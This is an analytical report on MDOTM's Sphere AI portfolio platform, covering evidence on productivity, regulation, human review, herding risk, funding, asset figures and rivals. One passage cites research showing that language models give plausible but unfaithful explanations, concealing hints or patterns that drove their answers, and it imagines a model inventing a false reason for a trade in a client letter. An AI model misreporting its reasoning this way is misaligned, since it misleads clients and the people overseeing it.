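The closest good measurement comes from general office writing. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave more than 400 professionals short tasks, such as writing press releases and delicate emails, and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with access took 40% less time, and evaluators rated their work 18% higher. However, the tasks were self-contained, so participants didn't have to check figures against a client's account.

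Checking the letters could easily become the main cost. At five minutes each, reading 2,000 letters takes 167 hours, or about four weeks of one person's time. Reading a random sample is a poor way to find isolated mistakes. If 20 of the 2,000 letters are wrong, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has a 36% chance of seeing none of the wrong ones, and would have to read about 280 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. It makes more sense to have software pick out the unusual accounts, such as those with exclusions or blocked trades, and have people read all the letters for those accounts.

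Morningstar's *How Active Fund Managers Are Using Generative AI* raises a longer-term problem. AI increases the need for experts who can check its work, but it also takes away the junior tasks that used to train them. Writing quarterly commentary is one such task, because an analyst who has to explain 50 portfolios soon learns what moves them.

### Reasons and stories

A letter can have every figure right and still give a false reason for a trade. Suppose rising prices have taken a client from 60% in shares to 64.3%, and the software follows a rebalancing rule and sells enough to return to 60%. The committee hasn't changed its view, and the software would have made the same sale if shares had looked cheap, as long as the target stayed at 60%. But a language model given the old and new weights, plus a house view that mentions high share prices, may write that the bank cut shares because they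 had become expensive, and the client will probably believe it.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects how a system reached its result. Language models are very good at producing plausible explanations but unreliable at producing faithful ones, even of their own answers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions after examples in which the correct answer was always "A". The models began to favour "A", but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave sensible-sounding arguments for the wrong answer.

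Newer models that write out their reasoning do somewhat better. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

Sphere's language model, by contrast, explains decisions that other software made. It has no access to that software's workings, only to what MDOTM sends it. A faithful commentary therefore depends on the "explainability data" that MDOTM mentioned in 2023 and does not appear to have described since. For forecasting models, such data often consist of scores for how much each input, such as inflation or a share's past return, affected the forecast. But *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) found that popular scoring methods often rank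 different inputs as most important to the same prediction.

Portfolio construction is easier to explain faithfully because the software can repeat the calculation with one thing changed. Suppose the committee is certain that shares will beat bonds by one point less than the market implies, and the client's mandate limits tracking error to 1%.

| Calculation | Weight in shares |
|---|---|
| As carried out for the client | 53.7% |
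| Without the committee's view | 60% |
| Without the tracking-error limit | 44% |
| With the committee only 50% confident | 53.7% |

The weight fell because of the view and stopped at 53.7% because of the limit. In an honest letter, the bank would tell the client that it thinks shares are expensive and that it cut them as far as the mandate allowed. It would be wrong to attribute the size of the cut to the committee's strong conviction, since half the conviction would have produced the same portfolio. Three extra calculations for each of 2,000 accounts would take less than two and a half minutes at the speed Boyd and colleagues measured on a laptop.

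MDOTM does not appear to have said whether StoryFolio receives results like these or a recorded reason for each trade. A bank could find out by requesting two letters about the same portfolio with the same figures, recording the sale as routine rebalancing for one letter and as a change of view for the other. If both letters give the same reason for the sale, the reason is made up in at least one of them.

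## 2022 to 2026: who answers for a portfolio that software proposes

If a letter to a client gives a false reason for a sale, or the sale breaks the client's limits, the client complains to the bank. MDOTM launched Sphere exclusively for institutional investors, as Security Informed reported, so the bank's clients normally have no contract with MDOTM and may never have heard of it.

MiFID II, the main EU law on investment services, requires a firm to check that its advice or portfolio decisions suit the client. Under Article 54 of a supplementary 2017 regulation, a firm that uses an automated or semi-automated system remains fully responsible for that check. The UK kept an equivalent rule after leaving the EU.

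The bank can try to recover its losses from MDOTM under their contract. MDOTM does not appear to have published its terms, but software vendors commonly cap their liability, often at about a year's fees. If a bank pays £300,000 a year and a fault costs each of 2,000 clients £500, the bank owes its clients £1 million and, with such a cap, recovers at most £300,000. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software but not purely financial losses, so clients can't use it to claim those losses from the vendor.

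### MDOTM's status in the UK

A firm needs authorisation or an exemption to do regulated financial business in the UK. *Understanding Appointed Representatives Under FSMA 2000* (2026), by the law firm Herrington Carmichael, explains that an appointed representative is exempt because it works under the "umbrella" of an authorised firm, its principal. The Next Web described MDOTM as an appointed representative in July 2026. FF News' profile of the company names Thornbridge Investment Management LLP as the principal, and business directories list both firms at 13 Austin Friars in the City of London. Principals can change, so a bank should confirm the name on the public register of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator.

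Thornbridge sells appointed representative services to investment firms. The firms keep their own identity and ownership while Thornbridge handles compliance, according to London Loves Business' *Thornbridge Investment Management extends Appointed Representative service to UK investment firms*. The arrangement makes Thornbridge answerable for MDOTM's regulated conduct, but it is not evidence that the FCA has examined MDOTM's models.

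A principal is responsible only for the business it has accepted in writing. In *Anderson v Sense Network* (2019), the Court of Appeal held that a network of financial advisers did not have to compensate the victims of a Ponzi scheme run by one of its representatives, because it had never accepted responsibility for that business. MDOTM does not appear to have published what its agreement covers. UK regulations allow an appointed representative to give investment advice but not to manage portfolios at its own discretion. Recommending particular funds to a bank can count as advice, but a general forecast for European shares does not. It is less clear how the law would classify licensing Portfolio Studio, in which the bank's staff enter the views and approve the result.

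### The UK: old duties, new guidance

The FCA has no separate rulebook for AI. It relies mainly on the Consumer Duty, which since 2023 has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and on the Senior Managers Regime, under which named executives answer for their parts of the business. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance commissioned by the FCA's board, found this framework sound. No firm that contributed wanted to change how senior managers are held accountable, though many were working out how to comply as they automated more.

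On 19 October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services*. The guidance concentrates on the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance, and operational resilience, according to a Latham & Watkins analysis in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). Latham expects closer supervision and advises firms to have their evidence ready. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* predicted enforcement over failings that the FCA had detected at more than 200 companies.

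The FCA has acknowledged that firms find it hard to judge whether a supplier's AI fits their own risk rules, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance*. The guidance also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers, O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because other companies had built it. According to WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), the FCA's position is that a lack of explainability doesn't excuse a breach.

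### The EU: suitability and the AI Act

Consob, Italy's markets regulator, addressed the subject in a 2022 study called *L'intelligenza artificiale nell'asset e nel wealth management*. By then, Italian banks had been selling AI-based mandates for several years.

EU-wide guidance followed in May 2024, when ESMA, the bloc's securities regulator, published *On the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It explains what MiFID II already requires and adds no new rules. A bank's board must understand how the bank uses AI. The bank must vet its vendors, check data for accuracy before the system uses it, review afterwards what clients received, and test how the system behaves in extreme markets. ESMA also expects records of the data sources, the algorithms and any changes to them.

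A bank using Sphere can't produce the last of these records alone. If MDOTM retrains its regime model in March and the bank's portfolios become more cautious in April, the bank needs to know about the retraining to explain the change. Its contract should therefore require MDOTM to notify it of model updates. Since January 2025, another EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has required financial firms' contracts for critical technology to include access and audit rights and a plan for leaving the supplier.

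The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging whether a person is creditworthy and pricing life and health insurance, but not choosing or rebalancing investments, so Sphere's ordinary use falls outside the strictest requirements. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those requirements from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest, without adding portfolio software to the list. The Act may affect StoryFolio more than Portfolio Studio, because it requires providers of text-generating systems to make their output detectable as AI-generated, with an exception for tools that only assist with standard editing.

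### The US: fiduciary duty and false AI claims

US investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty to give careful advice in the client's best interest and not put their own interests first. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said in a 2019 interpretation that clients can't waive this duty altogether. The duty applies in the same way when software proposes the portfolio. Banks that manage money themselves are generally not covered by the law on investment advisers, but banking regulators hold them to fiduciary rules too.

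In 2022 the SEC proposed requiring advisers to make specific checks on firms they outsource important work to, and in 2023 it proposed rules on conflicts of interest in predictive software. It withdrew both proposals in June 2025, leaving advisers to apply the general duty to vendors such as MDOTM.

The SEC's enforcement has focused more on whether firms use the AI they advertise. In March 2024 it announced its first settlements with investment advisers over such claims. Delphia, a Toronto firm, had said between 2019 and 2023 that it used its clients' own data in machine-learning models to pick investments. It had no such capability, and paid a penalty of $225,000. Global Predictions, in San Francisco, had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts." The SEC found these claims false, and the firm paid $175,000. Neither firm admitted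 or denied the findings.

Later cases involved more direct harm to investors. In October 2024 Rimar Capital and two of its executives agreed to pay $310,000 in penalties after raising almost $4 million from 45 investors with false claims about AI trading. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $42 million, with passing off the work of human staff as AI.

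No regulator appears to have accused MDOTM of anything similar. But the cases matter to its customers, because SEC rules require an adviser to have a reasonable basis for believing it can prove the factual claims in its advertising. An adviser that copies "superior alpha" or "AI-driven" from a vendor's brochure becomes responsible for the claim, and MDOTM has not published the evidence the adviser would need to support it.

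### What a human reviewer can check

MDOTM tells sceptical institutions that people stay in charge. The Mills Review distinguishes five roles for people, from an operator who uses AI as a tool to an observer who monitors a system acting within agreed limits. The approver, one step before the observer, authorises actions the AI has prepared. Portfolio Studio seems to give the bank's staff this role, but someone with an eight-hour day to approve trades for 2,000 accounts would have 14.4 seconds for each, which in practice is closer to observing than approving.

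Some errors are hard to see even with more time. In 2007, AXA Rosenberg, a quantitative investment firm, made a coding error in its risk model that no employee found until June 2009. A senior manager then told staff to keep quiet about it. The SEC found that the error had affected more than 600 client portfolios and cost them about $217 million. The firm repaid that amount in 2011 and paid a $25 million penalty. It had many employees who could have objected to an odd portfolio, but a portfolio built with a faulty risk estimate can look normal.

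Advice from a computer can also make experts worse at spotting errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
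|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than not when the computer was.

Business professionals have shown the same weakness. For *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants at BCG a case that combined a spreadsheet with interview notes. They chose the case because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. Of the consultants who worked without AI, 84.5% reached the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used it. Newer models would make fewer mistakes on such a case, which reduces the harm but also gives reviewers less practice at finding errors and more reason to stop looking for them.

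These experiments did not involve portfolio managers, who have their own data and can ask a colleague. People can also rely on algorithms too little. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often abandoned it, even after seeing it outperform a human forecaster. A bank that insists on human judgement may get needless overrides as well as careless approvals.

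### Safeguards that don't depend on attention

Software can check hard limits on every account, so people can concentrate on the exceptions. If the committee cuts the allocation to shares by five percentage points, for example, the bank could hold back any account where the software wants to trade more than 10% of the portfolio. If this rule flags 60 of the 2,000 accounts, the reviewer has eight minutes for each instead of 14.4 seconds. If it flags 1,000, someone should stop the batch and check the inputs.

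The danger is that nobody looks at accounts the software hasn't flagged. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Half the students had a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. When it failed to prompt them, those students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the computer.

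Checking a random sample of the unflagged accounts reduces this risk. A sample can easily miss isolated mistakes, like those in StoryFolio's letters, but is good at catching shared ones. If a wrong fund price has distorted 30% of the portfolios, a sample of 20 has a 99.9% chance of including at least one of them. The reviewer still has to notice the mistake. If the reviewer has a one-in-five chance of recognising each bad portfolio, roughly what the inexperienced radiologists managed, the chance of missing the problem altogether rises to 0.94²⁰, or 29%. The true risk is probably higher, because a reviewer who misses a mistake once is likely to miss it again.

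A bank can measure how well its staff catch faulty portfolios by planting some in the review queue. If it plants 40 over a year and staff catch 30, they catch about three-quarters of errors of that kind. The bank must remove the planted portfolios before any orders go to market.

To be able to find the cause afterwards, the bank should log each account's data, the model version, the views staff entered, the proposed and final weights, and the name of the approver. It should also log access to the models. The hedge fund manager Two Sigma paid $90 million in penalties in January 2025 because it had left known weaknesses in the controls on its models unfixed for years. An employee had made unauthorised changes that helped some funds and hurt others, and the firm repaid $165 million to the funds that were hurt.

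### If many banks follow the same signal

A mistake in one bank's portfolios harms that bank's clients. If many banks use the same model, they could sell the same assets at the same time and push prices down for everyone, even when the model is working as intended.

Something like this happened in August 2007. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo simulated a simple strategy of the type many quantitative funds were using. It lost 6.85% in three days, then gained 5.92% on the fourth. They concluded that one or more large funds had probably sold in a hurry, which caused losses at funds with similar holdings and forced them to sell too. Those funds used a lot of borrowed money, unlike a typical bank client's portfolio.

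Regulators take the risk of herding seriously but have little direct evidence that AI is causing it. The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that widespread use of AI in investing could lead firms to hold similar positions and react alike under stress. IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, listed dependence on a few outside providers among the main risks in its March 2025 report on AI in capital markets. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system for the G20, reported that authorities were still at an early stage in tracking AI use and lacked good data. In July 2026 the Mills Review also named herding as a possible result of shared models, data and infrastructure.

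Sphere alone is too small to move large markets. MDOTM links it to more than $100 billion of client money. If every one of those portfolios cut its allocation to shares by five percentage points, they would sell about $5 billion of shares, while hundreds of billions of dollars of US shares trade each day. The effect could be much larger in a small market, such as the bonds of mid-sized Italian companies, or if competing products learned similar signals from the same data.

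MDOTM's design offers a reply, which is that banks enter their own views and each client has different limits. This helps, but differences between banks tend to cancel out while a common signal doesn't. Suppose 60 equally large banks each change their share weight by a typical amount, and the correlation between any two banks' changes is ρ. The typical change in their combined holdings, as a fraction of what it would be if they all moved together, is

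√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/60)

With no correlation, this is 13%. With a correlation of only 0.2, it is already 46%.

Portfolio limits can dampen a sell-off or add to it. A contract that requires at least 55% in shares stops a client from joining a sell-off. But when volatility jumps, a limit on value-at-risk or tracking error can force banks with opposite views to reduce risk on the same day. Ordinary rebalancing calms markets because managers buy shares after prices fall, while a rule that responds to turbulence would sell them.

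MDOTM does not appear to have published how often banks leave Sphere's Market View unchanged or how closely its clients' trades are correlated, though it could calculate both from its own records. If most banks override the Market View, their portfolios may have little in common beyond the software.

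## The 2026 funding round, the asset figures and the US expansion

MDOTM built Sphere with less than $10 million from outside investors. On 30 June 2026 it announced a $27 million round of growth equity, which is investment in an established private company, usually for a minority stake. Tommaso Migliore, the chief executive, gave the news to Axios as an exclusive, and other outlets reported it the next day.

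Expedition Growth Capital, which has offices in London and Boston, led the round. MDOTM plans to use the money to expand abroad and to hire in AI research, engineering, product development, sales and client solutions. It puts the total invested in the company at $36.5 million, including this round. The other $9.5 million matches the €8.2 million raised in the 2018 and 2021 rounds, converted at the exchange rates of the time. The Next Web's statement that MDOTM "took a decade and $36.5mn to reach this point" therefore counts the new $27 million.

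James Hays joined the board alongside Expedition's Steve Twomey. Hays chairs IFC Advisors and used to run Wells Fargo Advisors, one of the largest US brokerage businesses. That experience is useful to a company trying to sell to American advisers. Migliore, chief scientist Federico Mazzorin and chief operating officer Federico Invernizzi hold the other seats, so management still has three of the five votes. Alberto Zaffignani, who joined the board with the 2021 round, is not among the listed members.

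### What the $27 million bought

MDOTM did not disclose its valuation, its revenue or how much of the $27 million went to the company itself.

Investors in a funding round can buy new shares from the company, existing shares from founders or early backers, or both. The company receives only the money paid for new shares. According to MDOTM's announcement, Expedition Growth Capital provides capital for growth and for "shareholder liquidity", meaning that it also buys shares from existing holders. When Expedition closed its $375 million third fund in December 2025, it said it specialised in minority stakes in companies "with a use but not a need for capital". Owners of such companies may be at least as interested in selling some of their shares as in raising cash.

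How much MDOTM can spend depends on how much of the round was new capital and how much went to shareholders. If $18 million was new capital, it would pay for 30 extra employees at $200,000 a year each for three years. The full $27 million would pay for 45. MDOTM promises "significant hiring", so presumably some of the money is new capital, but the announcement doesn't give the amount. If part of the round went to shareholders, the $36.5 million of "total investment in the company" includes money the company never received.

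The valuation depends on the size of the stake, which is also undisclosed. The company was worth $135 million if the $27 million bought 20% of the shares, or $67.5 million if it bought 40%.

The companies Expedition usually backs give a rough idea of MDOTM's revenue, though MDOTM could be an exception. According to F4 Fund, which profiles investors, Expedition looks for companies that are profitable or nearly so and have annual recurring revenue of about $3 million to $10 million or more. With 60 clients, revenue of $3 million to $10 million would average $50,000 to $167,000 per client.

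### What the company accounts show

MDOTM Ltd filed unaudited, abridged accounts for 2024, according to Endole, a directory that republishes data from the UK company register. The company had £792,000 in cash, net assets of £414,000 and six employees. It did not report turnover. Net assets rose by £156,000 during the year, but MDOTM issued new shares on 30 December 2024, so the increase doesn't prove that it made a profit.

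CorpSignals, another directory, lists eight employees and current assets of about £2.3 million, more than the £1.88 million Endole gives for all assets. The exact figures are in the filing itself. CorpSignals also classifies MDOTM Ltd as a small company, which requires meeting two of three limits on turnover, balance sheet and staff. MDOTM Ltd easily meets the last two, so it would qualify whatever its turnover.

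The six employees are clearly only part of the business, because MDOTM says more than 60 data scientists, engineers and finance experts work on Sphere. Most of them must work for other companies in the group or as contractors. Università Cattolica's brief for the student project names an Italian company, MDOTM SRL, and the three executives on the board all live in Italy. UK law doesn't require small groups to publish combined accounts, so the London filing may cover only part of the income and costs.

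Italian limited companies also file accounts, and anyone can buy a copy from the business register for a few euros. These accounts could also mislead, because if the Italian company employs the engineers and bills the London company for their work, its revenue would reflect salaries rather than sales to banks. An investor like Expedition would have seen the group's combined figures, and a bank thinking of depending on Sphere for several years has good reason to ask for them too.

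The $27 million will first appear in the UK accounts for 2026, which are due by the end of September 2027 if the company keeps its present accounting year.

### Is the middle of the process still manual?

Twomey justifies the investment by arguing that financial institutions spent a decade buying software for the back office, where staff settle trades and keep records, and for the screens that clients and advisers see, while the work between the two stayed in spreadsheets. Expedition thinks this gap has become more visible as firms try to manage more portfolios without hiring at the same pace (Bacudo, 2026, *MDOTM raises USD $27 million to expand AI platform*).

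The survey closest to this question is EY's from December 2024, which appears in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report EY produced with MDOTM. In the survey, 5% of European investment managers considered themselves leaders in adopting AI, 18% thought they were level with their peers and 32% had started within the past year. Almost all of the survey's percentages are consistent with a sample of 22 firms. If that was the sample size, the 5% represents one firm.

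The back office accounted for 56% of the AI uses these firms had already developed. That partly fits Twomey's account, but EY doesn't report a separate figure for rebalancing or for keeping portfolios in line with a house view. When asked which uses would matter most over the next six to 12 months, the managers chose summarising documents, automating the back office, searching internal knowledge, personalised advice and market analysis. Personalised advice includes tailoring portfolios at scale, which is what Portfolio Studio is for. The managers found risk management less promising, although the evidence for regime detection is stronger on risk than on returns.

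A gap in the software doesn't necessarily mean there is demand for a product to fill it. EY suggests that firms may have started in the back office because they didn't trust the algorithms' output enough to show it to clients. In the same survey, 64% said they didn't fully understand the technology, 59% considered their employees' skills insufficient, and only 14% had set up training. Half were unsure how regulation would affect them.

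Finovate reported that Giovanni Andrea Incarnato, EY's Italian wealth and asset management leader, recommended outside partners for firms that lack expertise. EY and MDOTM both sell that kind of help. But a manager who doesn't understand a model will struggle to supervise it, which is a good reason not to buy it.

The survey is two years old, and the managers in it already planned to triple their client-facing uses within a year. InvestmentNews' 2026 figures show much wider use among advisers, but mostly for meetings, research and summaries. SimCorp's finding that most investment firms lacked a real-time view of their data is closer to Twomey's point, though a firm with poor data can still rebalance with good software.

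Large managers have also started using AI in the middle of the process. Di Palma (2026) interviewed executives at four of them for *Dalla sperimentazione alla scala industriale*, an article in an Italian trade magazine. Eurizon, one of Italy's largest asset managers, already had tools that summarise market views and automatically write commentaries on fund performance. Arca Fondi, another Italian manager, said AI could speed up stress tests and help check whether a new fund's risks and costs suit its intended buyers. None of the four gave figures on time saved.

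Software for the middle of the process is not new, either. MSCI sells an optimiser, and BlackRock has sold Aladdin, its system for managing portfolios and risk, to other institutions for more than 20 years. Twomey is probably right that many firms still use spreadsheets for this work. Some may do so because of cost, old data systems or habit, which MDOTM would also have to overcome.

### From €750 million to $300 billion

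MDOTM has published four figures for the client money connected with its technology.

| Date | Amount | How MDOTM described it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Over €750 million | Assets under advisory |
| Undated, about 2022 | Over $22 billion | ALICE's inputs "contribute" to managing it |
| June 2026 | Over $100 billion | Assets under management that Sphere supports |
| October 2026 | Over $300 billion | Assets that Sphere supports |

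The definition behind these figures changed over the five years, so the apparent increase of more than 300-fold is not growth in a single measure. The narrowest measure, assets under advisory, covers money on which MDOTM gave investment advice that someone else carried out, as in the Italian mandates. The $22 billion figure comes from the student project brief. The brief probably dates from between the 2021 round and Sphere's launch in October 2022, because it mentions almost $10 million of funding and treats the software as a future product. An input "contributes" to managing a portfolio even if it is one of ten things the managers look at.

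MDOTM has not published a definition of "supports". Suppose a bank looks after $40 billion, and MDOTM advises on one $200 million mandate. Suppose also that Portfolio Studio rebalances $2 billion of the bank's client accounts, and that the investment committee reads Sphere's Market View before it sets the weights for $10 billion of discretionary portfolios. Depending on the definition, this client could add $200 million, $2 billion, $10 billion or $40 billion to the total.

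The two figures from 2026 are the hardest to reconcile. In June, MDOTM reported more than $100 billion in assets across more than 60 institutions. In October, MDOTM (2026) reported more than $300 billion, also across more than 60 institutions. The average per institution therefore rose from about $1.7 billion to $5 billion in three and a half months. Rising markets can explain only a small part of that increase. MDOTM does not appear to have explained the rest, or to have said whether it counted the assets the same way both times.

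The number of clients is easier to follow. MDOTM (2022) counted over 15 institutions in Sphere's pre-launch trial, so reaching 60 by June 2026 meant adding about one a month. Migliore says that "leading financial institutions" already run the platform in production, but the company hasn't said how many of the 60 do. EY found that many managers were stuck in what it calls the pilot paradox, where they could build a small trial fairly easily but failed to extend it to the rest of the firm. If the 60 clients include trials, the count is much weaker evidence of demand.

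### Who manages the money

Press reports have made the asset figures sound larger than they are. The Next Web's summary said that Sphere "already runs more than $100bn in assets", although the article itself later used "supports". Finovate referred to Sphere's "assets under management". After the October announcement, Disrupts' *MDOTM opens New York base as AI wealth platforms chase $300bn scale* said the company had "$300bn in assets under management". An AI assistant drafted that article and an editor checked it.

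The banks and asset managers, not MDOTM, manage this money and earn the management fees. As an appointed representative, MDOTM couldn't manage portfolios at its own discretion in the UK. When US investment advisers report assets under management to the Securities and Exchange Commission, they must use a set definition, which covers securities portfolios that they supervise or manage continuously and regularly. A software vendor can choose its own method for counting "supported" assets.

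The distinction matters when estimating MDOTM's size from these figures. An asset manager with $100 billion that charged the industry's average net fee of 23 basis points would have revenue of $230 million a year. If MDOTM earned one basis point, it would receive $10 million on $100 billion, $30 million on $300 billion, and only €75,000 on the 2021 figure of €750 million.

MDOTM's prices are not public, so the one basis point is only an illustration. Software companies often charge a fixed subscription for each firm, user or account. If MDOTM does, a client that connects three times as much money to Sphere may pay nothing extra, and the jump from $100 billion to $300 billion would be weak evidence of revenue growth.

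MDOTM's team has roughly doubled since Financial IT reported on the 2021 round, while all the asset figures have grown far faster. This is normal because software can serve more assets without more people. But the team's size suggests that MDOTM was still a small company when it raised the $27 million.

### Morgan Stanley, Amundi and Zurich Bank

MDOTM names three of its clients in the funding announcement, and none of them appears to have described how it uses Sphere. One of them, Zurich Bank, is probably the insurer Zurich's Italian bank, which works through a network of financial advisers, and not the much larger Zürcher Kantonalbank in Switzerland.

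Morgan Stanley has many AI tools of its own, including two introduced in 2024 that the business school IMD describes. Debrief uses OpenAI's technology to take notes in meetings between advisers and clients, and AskResearchGPT answers questions for the investment bank's staff. According to OpenAI, Morgan Stanley tests every AI use on realistic tasks before deployment, and experts review the results. If Sphere went through the same process, Morgan Stanley would have the kind of test results that MDOTM hasn't published.

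Amundi, Europe's largest asset manager, is an even less obvious customer, since its subsidiary Amundi Technology sells ALTO, a rival family of platforms, to the investment and wealth management industry. Amundi also says it is building AI infrastructure for its own needs. A company of that size may still buy a specialist tool for one team or country.

Amundi manages more than €2 trillion, so 5% of its assets would be over €100 billion, roughly the total MDOTM reported for all its clients in June. Unless that total was far too low, Sphere was probably connected with only a small part of Amundi's business.

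MDOTM's best-documented client relationships are still with small Italian firms such as Banca Profilo and the Sella group, which announced what they had bought. Its famous clients are evidence that it can get through a large institution's purchasing process, which usually includes checks on security and data protection, but not of how many portfolios depend on the software or whether anyone is pleased with it. A prospective client could ask Morgan Stanley or Amundi for a reference and find out which team uses Sphere, how much money that team manages with it, and how often the team changes what the software proposes.

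### Selling through American platforms

MDOTM expanded its New York office in October 2026. The company had planned since 2021 to open an office there in 2022, and it already listed New York among its offices in June 2026, so the Disrupts headline about a new base was wrong. The larger office is meant to give US clients better access to the team and speed up support for institutions adopting AI, according to Asset Servicing Times' *MDOTM expands its New York office*. Migliore said US demand was strong but did not say how many clients the company has there.

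MDOTM also appointed Paul Rojek as head of partnerships to sell through turnkey asset management programs (TAMPs), broker-dealer groups and trading platforms. A TAMP is a firm that takes over investment models, trading, billing and reports for independent advisers. Broker-dealer groups are licensed to trade securities for clients, and the largest have thousands of affiliated advisers. Trading platforms carry out trade orders.

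MDOTM wants these firms to distribute "custom models downstream". Usually, the platform adds an investment team's model portfolio to a menu, an adviser picks it for a client, and the platform makes the trades whenever the weights change.

One agreement can therefore reach many advisers. If 50 of a broker-dealer group's 1,000 advisers each put $10 million into models built with Sphere, that adds $500 million without 50 separate sales. MDOTM had already tried something similar with WealthAi's marketplace.

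This route has drawbacks. The platforms already rebalance accounts, so MDOTM might end up supplying forecasts and model weights while the platforms' software does the work Portfolio Studio was built for. Competing on price would also be difficult, because large asset managers often let advisers use their model portfolios for free and earn fees from their own funds in those portfolios. MDOTM has no funds to sell, so it has to charge for the model itself. But it also has no reason to favour one manager's funds over another's, and an adviser who takes the fiduciary duty seriously may be willing to pay for that.

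American advisers manage many taxable accounts, so MDOTM will also have to compete with tools that take tax into account, such as those from 55ip and Vise.

Selling through platforms could also make the asset figures harder to interpret. If a TAMP with $50 billion on its system offers Sphere's models and advisers put $500 million into them, only the smaller number reflects demand for them. MDOTM would need to state which one it counts.

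MDOTM does not appear to have announced another round, an acquisition or a major new client between the New York expansion and early December 2026.

### Rivals with more money

Several companies that sell AI to wealth managers have raised money, some of them much more than MDOTM. The companies automate different tasks.

Nevis, which raised $70 million in a round reported in November, aims to give advisers one screen for all the separate programs they use. Advisers call having to switch between systems the swivel-chair problem. In InvestmentNews' *Nevis raises $70M* (2026), Ben Henry-Moreland and Michael Kitces accept that the product is useful but question whether enough firms will pay for another layer on top of their existing software. Many rivals are also trying to offer a single screen.

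The Next Web mentioned, without naming it, a US company founded by former quantitative analysts at the hedge fund Citadel that had raised $78 million to build an AI system for wealth managers. Pave Finance has raised less, about $15 million, for software that helps advisers build personalised portfolios. *Astraeus launches AI-native wealth platform for firms* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the New York start-up has raised more than $10 million for a system that lets advisory firms use AI under central controls without replacing their older software.

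| Company | Money raised | Main task | Overlap with Sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDOTM | $36.5 million in total | Forecasts, portfolio construction, rebalancing and commentary | |
| Founded by former Citadel quants | $78 million | AI system for wealth managers | Unclear |
| Nevis | $70 million in its latest round | One screen over an adviser's programs | Small |
| Pave Finance | About $15 million | Personalised portfolios | Large |
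| Astraeus | More than $10 million | Controlled use of AI with existing systems | Small |

Of these, Pave competes most directly with MDOTM on the task, while Nevis competes more for the same budget, because a firm that has just paid for a new interface over its old systems may not want to add a portfolio engine in the same year. If Nevis succeeds, it could also bring MDOTM customers, as WealthAi's marketplace is supposed to do.

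The money raised shows what investors expect, but it isn't evidence that the software works. MDOTM supports its claims with an asset total, a client count, three well-known names and some industry awards. A rival could take business from it by publishing better evidence, such as how long a client took to update all its accounts, and how many errors occurred, before and after adopting the software.

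### Buying or building

MDOTM also competes with its potential clients' own engineers. A manager with good staff can build much of this software. The mathematics of portfolio construction is in textbooks, free programs solve the optimisation problem on an ordinary laptop, and general AI models can write client letters and code. Anthropic has sold a version of its Claude models for financial firms since July 2025. Banks are also using AI for their own customers, and The Next Web cites an AI assistant from Starling, a British online bank.

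Building software in-house makes most sense for the largest firms. Suppose four people, at $200,000 each, could build and maintain a system for $800,000 a year. For a wealth manager with $2 billion of client assets, that is four basis points of those assets, a heavy cost when its profit is perhaps eight. It would do better to buy from MDOTM, as long as MDOTM charged well under $800,000 a year. A manager with $2 trillion would hardly notice the expense of building, which would be a thousandth as large relative to its assets.

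MDOTM's product is therefore probably best suited to small and medium-sized institutions, even though its announcements feature two very large firms. A large firm might still buy Sphere to save a year or two of development or to get a second opinion on its forecasts. But it would be well placed to negotiate a lower price, and it could stop using Sphere once its own system was ready.

Large suppliers can also add the same features to systems that clients already use. In 2025 BlackRock added a tool called Auto Commentary to Aladdin Wealth, its software for wealth managers. The tool turns portfolio analysis into text for advisers, which is close to what StoryFolio does. Morgan Stanley was its first user.

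General AI models threaten StoryFolio most, because they all draft paragraphs from figures well. They are less of a threat to the parts of Sphere that depend on a bank's own records. Someone has to connect a general model to information such as which clients exclude energy companies and what each one paid for their shares, and the bank then still needs limit checks, approvals and a log of every change. MDOTM can charge for having already done that work. How much it can charge will depend on how long a competent engineer with a good AI model needs to do the same, and that time is getting shorter.
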